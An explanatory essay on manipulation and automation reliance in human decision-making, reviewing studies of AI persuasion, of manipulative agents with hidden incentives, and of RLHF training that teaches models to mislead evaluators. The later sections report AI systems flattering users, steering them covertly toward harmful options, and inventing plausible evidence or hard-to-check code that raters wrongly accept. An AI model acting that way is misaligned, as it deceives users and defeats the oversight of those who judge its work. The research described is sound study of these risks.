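# How manipulation and reliance on automated systems weaken human judgement

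## Where judgement can fail between evidence and decision

People who make decisions for a living, such as clinicians, pilots, officials and commanders, can go wrong even with good evidence within reach. Another person may manipulate them, which roughly means influencing them by getting round or impairing their reasoning. Philosophers and lawyers study this kind of influence. People can also make mistakes without being manipulated, because they work with a machine that is usually right and have stopped checking it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have written about this problem since at least the early 1990s, when much of the work concerned pilots.

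Research on manipulation developed largely separately from research on reliance on automated systems. AI has brought the two subjects together, because one system can now summarise the evidence, recommend an action and argue for it in conversation. Both subjects centre on the decision-maker, the person who has to judge the case and answers for the outcome.

### Five stages and a water plant

A decision has roughly five stages: noticing that there is something to decide, gathering evidence, weighing it, choosing, and learning from the result. For example, an official at a regional water authority has to decide whether to close a treatment plant that supplies 80,000 people. She reads a briefing that an AI system wrote overnight from sensor readings, laboratory results, maintenance logs and customer complaints.

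Suppose an official is using an automated system's briefing to decide whether to close a water plant, and one sensor recorded cloudy water at 2 a.m. If the system left that reading out, she won't notice anything wrong. If the reading is in the annex, she can gather more evidence by ringing the plant or asking the laboratory for a fresh sample, or she can rely on the briefing alone. She then weighs the cloudy reading against three clear ones and asks whether a broken sensor is more likely than bad water. Next she chooses between closing the plant, leaving it open and telling residents to boil their water, on a form that may already have one of the boxes ticked. Any chance to learn from the decision comes weeks later, if at all. If she left the plant open and nobody fell ill, she will probably conclude that the briefing was sound, though she may just have been lucky. If she closed it, she may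 never find out what would have happened otherwise.

Real decisions are less orderly than this, and people return to earlier stages. But the order matters, because care at a late stage can't make up for a loss at an early one. The official can weigh four readings flawlessly and still be wrong if there was a fifth to consider.

### Three sources of failure

Suppose the briefing wrongly advises keeping the plant open. Someone may have intended this, such as a contractor who fears an inspection and has falsified the maintenance log the system uses. The error may also be a by-product of design or training. For example, the vendor may have tuned the system on ratings from officials, who gave higher marks to short, reassuring briefings, so the system now produces them. Or the official may have adjusted to a tool that is usually right. The cloudy reading was in the annex, but she stopped opening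 the annex after two hundred good briefings.

These look identical from her desk, but their remedies have little in common. The authority has to catch the contractor, the vendor has to change the training, and her employer has to change how she works. The sources also combine. A contractor who knows that she skips the annex only has to put the bad reading there.

The by-product case is the hardest to accept, because an influence that works well looks planned. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, answers this by looking at function. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, and a video recommender may have the function of keeping people watching, whether or not any designer intended this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, use a similar division for the risks of general-purpose AI. They list manipulation under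 malicious use and threats to human autonomy under systemic risks, with malfunctions as a further category. The two divisions match only loosely, because a system that writes soothing briefings because its raters liked them is doing what its training rewarded, so it isn't malfunctioning.

| Mechanism | Stage mainly affected | Is intent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation in conversation | Weighing, choosing | Philosophers disagree |
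| Sycophancy: an AI system agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy | Weighing, learning | No |
| Dark patterns: interface features that lead users to choices they would not make if informed and unhurried | Choosing | No, though often present |
| Selection and ordering of what the person sees | Noticing, gathering | No |
| Over-reliance on automated advice | Gathering, weighing | No |
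| Vigilance decrement: people detect fewer rare events the longer they monitor | Noticing | No |
| Deskilling: people lose an ability because automation has replaced practice | Weighing, learning | No |

### Forms of influence

Whether manipulation must be intentional depends on what manipulation is, and several other kinds of influence resemble it. Suppose the manager wants to keep the plant open and tries to influence the official. If he sends her the laboratory results and points out that the same sensor failed in March, he is using rational persuasion, because he gives her reasons and evidence she can examine. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, would also count an open incentive, such as an offer to pay for water tankers, as persuasion, because she can recognise it as an incentive and turn it down.

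Coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative, for instance if the manager can get her sacked and threatens to. It doesn't interfere with her reasoning, because she has to think clearly to see that she has no way out. Deception gives her a false belief, for example through a forged laboratory result. A nudge (the term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein) changes how a choice is laid out in a way that predictably shifts what people do, without removing any option or changing the incentives much. The manager nudges her if he designs the form and puts "keep open" at the top.

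At the end of the call he also says, "We all remember January," knowing that she still feels bad about a needless closure last winter. Most people would call this manipulation. The remark is true and isn't a threat, but it contains no information about the water.

Nudges can be manipulative too, and writers disagree about when. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. A nutrition label does neither. They are less sure about Minnesota, which told its residents that 90% of them pay their taxes. The figure was true, but residents may not have realised why they were being told it. Defenders of nudging point out that every form has to list something first, so some influence is unavoidable. Robert Noggle responds with an analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March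 2026). Passengers on a packed subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), an experimental study from Google DeepMind, distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in how a person is influenced, and on the study's definition manipulation always does some, even when it fails. Outcome harm lies in the resulting belief or act, so it depends on whether the influence works and whether the change is bad for the target. If the remark about January makes the official keep the plant open out of guilt, and the water turns out to be clean, she has suffered only process harm. The distinction matters in law because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative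 practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Their version of outcome harm is too narrow for people who decide on behalf of others, because an official's mistake about the water harms the residents who drink it. The "always" in process harm can also be challenged. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, counts much ordinary tact as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities to get a conversation going, and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. A more common view is that other considerations can defeat or outweigh a presumption against manipulation. Someone who uses a manipulative trick to stop a friend going back to an abusive partner may be right to do so, though another way would have been better.

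### Three accounts and a guilt trip

The main accounts of manipulation disagree about a case devised by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and over a weekend he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. She feels guilty and cancels the trip.

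Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence. In their view, it takes away a person's authorship of her decision, whereas if she knows that someone is trying to influence her, she can take that into account. Manipulation doesn't require a lie. In one of their examples, friends who want you to drink less post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. Because you don't know that they planned this, they have manipulated you, even if you agree that you should drink less. On this account, Mike doesn't manipulate Janice, because he hides nothing. Either the guilt was irresistible, in which case he coerced her, or she could have resisted it and acted on a bad reason.

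Noggle's 1996 account starts from the target's state of mind. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant. A manipulator tries to make one of them fall short, judged by the manipulator's own standard. Mike sincerely thinks Janice should feel extreme guilt, so he is again innocent of manipulation, but for a different reason. Other writers use an objective standard, under which he manipulated her if the guilt was excessive.

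Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, rates Noggle's approach the most significant attempt to define manipulation, but it always had trouble accounting for nagging and peer pressure, which don't deceive anyone. Noggle's 2025 version tries to fix this by defining manipulation as inducing a mistake, which can be either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. If Mike pressures Janice to cancel her plans, and she gives in while still thinking she should go, the newer version counts this as manipulation.

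Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, looks at what the manipulator doesn't care about. M acts manipulatively towards S if M uses some method to get S to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons there may be for it. Klenk counts Mike's weekend as manipulation. Presumably Mike picked his words because they would hurt, and would have picked them whether or not they showed Janice anything. One could argue the point, since her parents' fear is arguably a reason to stay at home and Mike did reveal it. The verdict hangs on why he chose those words, which is hard to establish from outside. (Klenk first called this carelessness and later renamed it indifference, because schemers can be very careful people.)

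Klenk also argues against the hidden-influence view without relying on intuitions about guilt trips. If manipulation has to be hidden, then a car salesman hasn't manipulated a buyer who sees through his flattery. Whether the salesman is guilty of manipulation would therefore depend on how alert his customer is. The view also suggests that victims are partly to blame, and that governments can deal with manipulation by educating the public and leaving the salesmen alone. Susser and colleagues can answer part of this objection. They agree that manipulation, like deception, only happens when it succeeds, so they prefer to judge practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's flattery can count as such a practice whether or not this buyer falls for it.

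Defining manipulation by indifference also has the drawback of being broad. For Klenk, a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks such arguments win elections is still acting manipulatively, and so are many parents of small children. He accepts this because he doesn't use "manipulative" as a condemnation, but he concedes that his account risks including too many generative AI systems.

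The choice of account affects whether the AI-written briefing counts as manipulative. If training on approval ratings made the briefing soothing, nobody set out to hide anything or to induce a feeling they thought unsuitable. It would therefore probably not be manipulative on the hidden-influence view or Noggle's 1996 account. It would be on Klenk's, because the aim of revealing reasons to the official doesn't explain the briefing's wording. Klenk's test seems more useful for finding where judgement fails, because an investigator can look up a system's training objective, whereas nobody can look up Mike's aims.

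### Errors without a manipulator

Judgement can also fail when no one is manipulating it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, over other available evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) insist in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a person who wrongly relies on a system when no available evidence contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias.

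A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. In a simulator, some pilots made this error when they followed a faulty automated checklist and shut down the engine that wasn't on fire. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a pilot using autopilot may not notice the aircraft drifting off its planned altitude, even with the altimeter in plain view, because no alert sounded. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its risk of error warrants, so the official who never opens the annex is complacent even when the briefing is right.

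Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias by what the person knew. In the weak form, she never looks at the contrary evidence, which they compare to complacency and, plausibly, negligence. In the strong form, which they call deference, she has seen the evidence and follows the system anyway. Of the five stages, the weak form is a failure to gather and the strong form a failure to weigh. A clearer annex might therefore help an official who wasn't reading it, but do little for one who has read the cloudy figure and trusts the system more. Researchers still disagree about whether the root cause is saved effort and limited attention or too much trust. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude cases where the workload was unreasonable, which seems right, because an official with ninety seconds per briefing is overloaded and the blame belongs to whoever set the schedule.

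Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can fail at this by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. For example, people who have watched an algorithm make mistakes often avoid it afterwards, even when it demonstrably outperforms them, a pattern researchers call algorithm aversion. Researchers can therefore learn very little from how often people agree with a system unless they also know how often the system was right.

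Two rates describe how accurate an alarm is. The hit rate is the share of real problems that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a contamination alarm runs for 1,000 days and the water is bad on 10 of them. If it sounds on 9 of those 10 days, its hit rate is 90%. If it also sounds on 99 of the 990 clean days, its false-alarm rate is 10%. Only 9 of the 108 alarms, or one in twelve, are real, even though neither rate looks terrible.

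### Why good shortcuts are weak points

Trusting the briefing is usually sensible. Suppose a full check takes three hours and one briefing in two hundred contains a serious error. An official who checks every briefing then spends 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks, for each error she catches. A check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the time the check takes. That is true for a plant that supplies 80,000 people but not for a routine notice, and an official who got used to trusting briefings on routine notices also trusts them when deciding about the plant.

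Psychologists describe people as cognitive misers, who put as little mental effort into a decision as they can and rely on a simple cue instead of a demanding search. Jovchevski and colleagues note that some philosophers regard biases as neutral in themselves and perhaps indispensable, because evidence usually leaves too many possibilities open and people need some way to narrow them down.

A mental shortcut works as long as its cue matches the truth, so anyone who can change the cue without changing the truth can use the shortcut to mislead. People rely on examples that come easily to mind and on what their friends believe, and they react differently to the same fact when it is worded differently. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate. Susser and colleagues argue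 that because such tendencies are widespread and predictable, manipulators can easily treat them as vulnerabilities. Manipulators need no special insight into the victim, though they can expect better results the more closely they tailor their approach to that person.

The rate of one error in two hundred also applies only to ordinary mornings. A contractor with something to hide will doctor the log on the day that matters, when the official's long experience of the system is almost no guide to how far she can trust it. Training can do similar damage without a contractor. If a system gets high ratings for sounding thorough, further training will make it sound more thorough, and she will no longer be able to judge from a briefing's tone whether anything was checked.

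## Persuasion and manipulation in conversation with AI

The water official can't argue back when she reads a briefing. If the system also has a chat window, she can type that the cloudy reading worries her, and it can reply with six reasons why sensors of that kind misread in cold weather. Some of those reasons may help her. But the system is also more likely to change her mind in a conversation than through a briefing, and researchers have begun to measure how much more likely.

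In most of their experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement, often about government policy, from 0 to 100. They then chat by text with a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' final ratings. An effect of ten points means that agreement was ten points higher on average than in the control group, whether because of good arguments or tricks.

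### Why conversation persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than reading its message, which made the conversation 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.6 points, or 52%. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so they probably contained far more text than the message. The comparison therefore can't show whether the conversations were more persuasive because the model answered people's objections or because it gave them more to read.

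The amount of information people hear does seem to matter a great deal. The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, which included using facts and evidence, telling stories, fitting arguments to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, a doorstep technique in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences. Asking for facts worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral arguments and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. The researchers also counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could look up. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between all the versions they tried.

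### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Trained debaters can also supply facts quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether such debaters could persuade people as well as AI does. They ran four experiments, registering their plans before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, a human or an AI model argued for one of ten UK policies, and nobody told the participants which they were talking to. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all of them had the facts-and-evidence instruction.

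| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 more per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 more per conversation, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
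| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the policies themselves and were offered a bonus that rose with their effect relative to the AI's, so a debater who matched the AI would have earned £15 a conversation. None did, and the highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, four points below the AI average.

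Coaching helped the debaters a little, if at all. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI, reread their earlier conversations with scores, and saw what the AI would have said in their place. They then made about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. Compared only with the AI conversations from the same experiment, they were 6.0 points less persuasive before coaching and 4.1 points less persuasive after it.

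The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take two points, when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without these limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater's averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The limits also reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants rated its arguments nearly 12 points weaker, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by the same amount. Their sense of being understood fell by about 7 points.

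The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate the effect of having more to read from that of having less time to think of a reply. It also doesn't show why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, a long list may be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular reader, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. The data fit all three explanations, but the difference matters for the official. She can at least be right for good reasons if she is responding to the content of the claims, whereas if she is counting them, she is relying on a cue that a language model can produce very easily.

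In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' effect.

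### Accuracy

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a web-searching model to check 466,769 claims. The model rated 81% of them accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

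The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would have an effect of 15.9 points. Conversations under those settings contained about 22 checkable claims, of which roughly 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

False claims don't necessarily persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the simplest explanation is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones.

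People are poor at noticing when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. At 37 claims in a fourteen-minute chat, a reader has under half a minute to check each one. All the reasons are available for her to examine, as rational persuasion requires, but in practice she has time for only two or three.

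### Size, training and tailoring

Larger models persuade somewhat better. In the 2025 experiments, models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than that, though they were probably the same size, which suggests that the last stages of training can matter more than a tenfold increase in computing power.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would shift opinion most. This made open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive, but added only 0.6 points on average to commercial models. One small open model rose from about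 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. The second model did not take accuracy into account, and the open models' share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. A group with modest resources could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot with none of a commercial chatbot's safeguards.

Tailoring increased persuasion much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Akbulut and colleagues note that an earlier study by Matz and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile, and they suggest that the two teams may have meant different things by personalisation. Any conversation is also already tailored to some extent, so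 the small gain reflects only what the extra information added. If the official types that she is worried about children at the local school, for example, the model can talk about the school without having a file on her.

### Emotional pressure in the DeepMind evaluation

The models in these experiments had no instructions to manipulate people, except for the one that researchers told to make things up. In the Google DeepMind evaluation, researchers instructed some models to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants talked with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. Another third talked with a model that had the covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and which the researchers had told not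 to deceive anyone or invent facts. The control group turned over six digital cards with short arguments that also favoured one side, so the studies compare slanted conversation with slanted text.

The tasks were somewhat realistic. In the policy studies, participants considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, and could then donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group that shared their final view. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could stake what seemed to be a real bonus of about $1 on the result. In health, they chose between two food supplements and could spend their bonus on a trial of one. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements didn't exist.

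The study measured changes in belief in two ways. People who began on the side opposed to the position the model or cards were meant to promote counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. The rest counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below are calculated from the study's participant counts.

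| Outcome | Cards | AI with covert goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The conversations had the largest effect in finance, the only domain in which they clearly changed what people did with money. In health, the model with only a covert goal did no better than the cards, and it was worse at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards (50% against 58%). However, the health cards were presented as reviews from other users and persuaded better than the cards in the other domains. The model's built-in caution about medical topics may also have made it dull, since participants found it more repetitive and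 less knowledgeable there. The health result therefore doesn't show that people are hard to mislead about their health. Results from India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so one country's figures are a poor guide to another's.

The manipulative cues were appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning a group, and making users doubt the people around them or their own perception. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where at least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Yet the two versions changed people's policy views about equally often. The version with instructions to manipulate did change more beliefs in the health conversations and strengthen more in the finance conversations.

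Some cues may even backfire. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the model's favour, while maligning a group or casting doubt on others was associated with more. These correlations are not corrected for the number of comparisons, and causation could run in the other direction, since a model may appeal to fear when the person it's talking to is already resisting.

Another language model counted the cues. Its labels matched expert labels on 95% of clear examples but matched those of human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is wide enough that their order is probably right, but the counts are too rough to justify reporting either figure to a decimal place.

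### Agents with hidden incentives

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave people choices with a best answer, which the opinion studies couldn't do. Their 233 participants each faced three scenarios, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the buyer could afford, and one with a low price but a costly subscription.

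Participants rated the options, talked with one of three AI agents built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first agent tried to help. The second had a hidden incentive to steer the user to a harmful option. It earned 100 points for a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the good one. The third had the same incentive and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and flattery.

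In the financial scenarios, participants shifted to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden-incentive agent, 59.6% with the agent that also had the tactics, and 28.3% with the helpful agent. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The financial figures come from the paper's results, but its abstract gives 62.3% for the hidden-incentive agent and 35.8% for the helpful one, which would make the difference smaller but still large.

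Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm and that elaborate tactics add little. The DeepMind results in policy also suggest this. But in the Sabour study, even the agent without the list of tactics had the participant's personality traits and instructions to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, so a capable model would hardly need the list.

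Most participants noticed nothing wrong. In the financial scenarios, 87% of those who talked with the hidden-incentive agent called it helpful, compared with 98% for the helpful agent. The researchers didn't ask about ulterior motives, and only 13% mentioned any sign of one, compared with 29% for the agent with the list of tactics. The tactics made the agent easier to catch and added little or no influence, which gives someone with bad intentions a reason to leave them out. In the emotional scenarios, hardly anyone was suspicious of either manipulative agent.

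### From paid participants to real decisions

These findings come from studies, mostly of paid volunteers who had agreed to sit and read. Outside a study, few people will spend fourteen minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. This is a strong objection to forecasts that AI will swing elections, but it is weaker when applied to people at work, such as an official who has to engage with the system as part of her job.

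A bigger problem is that the stakes were low. Sabour's participants chose on behalf of an imaginary person, the donors gave away pence, and many people in the opinion studies may never have thought much about the policy in question. Knowledge offers some protection. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. That is less protection than one would hope for, but the better-informed participants were still members of the public, and none of these experiments tested professionals on a case from their own field. The experiments also did not test persuaders whom participants already knew and trusted, such as colleagues, who might be more persuasive than either a debater or an AI.

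The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers gave people from the charity experiment a new £1, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they donated.

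This is reassuring for people's politics, at least after a single conversation, since none of these studies tested repeated ones. But the official decides about the plant once, this morning, and returning to her earlier view in March won't help the residents. An average shift can also understate the effect on people who are close to switching sides. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

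On a more optimistic reading, much of the persuasion is simply information. If a model gives someone twelve relevant facts they didn't have, they ought to shift their view. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point and add that AI persuasion should be compared with what people would have heard otherwise, since much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading. In their data, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. The opinion experiments can't show whether people were informed or misled, because policy questions have no agreed correct answer and a ten-point shift may be towards the truth. In Sabour's study, the financial choices did have a best option, and the direction of the shift depended on the agent's goal. With the helpful agent, 32% of choices moved to the best option, compared with about 5% with the two manipulative agents.

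### Disclosure, warnings and training

Telling people that they're talking to a machine doesn't protect them against persuasion. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. Inattention can't explain this, because 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it. The chatbot was less persuasive when participants learned that it was trying to persuade them. That fits the view that people can allow for influence they know about, but this protection depends on someone disclosing the aim. A vendor with a hidden incentive won't do that, and a system that acquired its slant in training may have no aim to disclose.

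Warnings about a system's faults change people's opinions of it more than their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered study of 2,610 people who chatted with a sycophantic AI system. Some saw a banner above the conversation that warned them about the sycophancy. Compared with people who saw no banner, they thought the system was less objective, but they were about as susceptible to its advice and felt just as understood by it.

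Some evidence supports brief training, though not for this problem. In a randomised trial with 151 participants, reported in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, Aydin (2025) gave some of them a three-minute lesson on thinking first and always verifying. They answered 65.3% of a set of AI-related security questions correctly, against 57.4% for the others. The trial was small, was run by a single independent researcher, and didn't involve a chatbot arguing back. Learning to verify claims also doesn't give people the time to check 37 of them.

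A second AI system used to do the checks needs testing too. When Aydin put similar advice into the instructions of seven language models, six of them repeated planted false claims more often than before.

The best-supported protection may be to hold AI to the length and pace of human messages, which the researchers did for another purpose. This cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or roughly a third. An employer could set a similar limit on a decision-support chatbot, for instance by allowing it three sourced claims per reply and making the official ask for more. The official would also get correct information more slowly. Nobody has yet shown that such a limit improves decisions rather than just making people harder to persuade.

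### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative conduct, including, as Akbulut and colleagues note, subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The ban applies only where significant harm is actual or likely, so it doesn't cover a failed attempt that was never likely to cause such harm, however underhand it was.

Many small harms fall below the legal threshold when considered one at a time. If a shopping assistant with a hidden incentive steers a customer to a fitness tracker with an overpriced subscription, it may cost her a few pounds a month. Across a million customers, this adds up to a large sum, though the assistant may not have harmed any one of them significantly. Akbulut and colleagues measured effects below the legal threshold partly because low-level harm to individuals can add up in this way.

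Their main reason was research ethics, which creates a problem for enforcement. The word "likely" means that a regulator needn't wait for the damage, but it does need some evidence of what a system would do when much is at stake. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to get that evidence, so their experiments will always use low stakes, such as invented supplements and a bonus of a dollar or so. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to more serious cases.

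A chatbot that talked the official into keeping a contaminated plant open would easily meet the harm condition. The dispute would be over whether it had manipulated her. If its operator had told it to frighten her or play on her guilt, those instructions would be good evidence that it had. If it had only given her forty claims in fifteen minutes, most of them true, manipulation would be much harder to prove.

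## Flattery and dependence in systems trained for approval

If a vendor tunes its system on officials' ratings, the system can learn to write soothing briefings even though nobody asked for them. Chatbots can learn to flatter in the same way, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them or sound certain. Training on ratings may also produce wrong answers that are hard to spot.

### How ratings come to reward the wrong thing

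The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a chatbot's replies. Asking them about every reply would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. The chatbot then writes many more replies, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that the reward model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things that training for approval can confuse: whether a reply is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is, and whether the reward model gives it a high score. Training optimises only the score. That does little harm while the replies that look correct are also correct. But training also favours some replies that score higher only because hurried people miss their mistakes.

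Suppose the briefing system shows the official two drafts each morning and records which one she picks. One says the water is fine, and the other says it is probably fine but one sensor disagrees. She picks the shorter draft every time. It is right on 199 mornings out of 200, and on the other morning she can't tell it is wrong because the laboratory results won't arrive for days. The vendor now has 200 recorded choices in favour of leaving out the sensor, though neither the official nor the vendor wanted that.

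Companies can also train models on ratings from their own customers, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this adds the risk of a model learning what wins approval from particular kinds of people, because customers' messages reveal a good deal about them. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can only learn from paid ratings what wins approval from raters in general.

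### Convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on ratings makes errors harder to catch. They trained a small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes per question to judge the model's answer, with the passage in front of them and higher pay for correct judgements. A second model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one.

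After the model's training, the readers accepted 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the reward model, and the students accepted 14.3 points more of the programs, though correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The share of wrong programs that students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

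After training, the model invented more plausible evidence, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a student wrote. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests.

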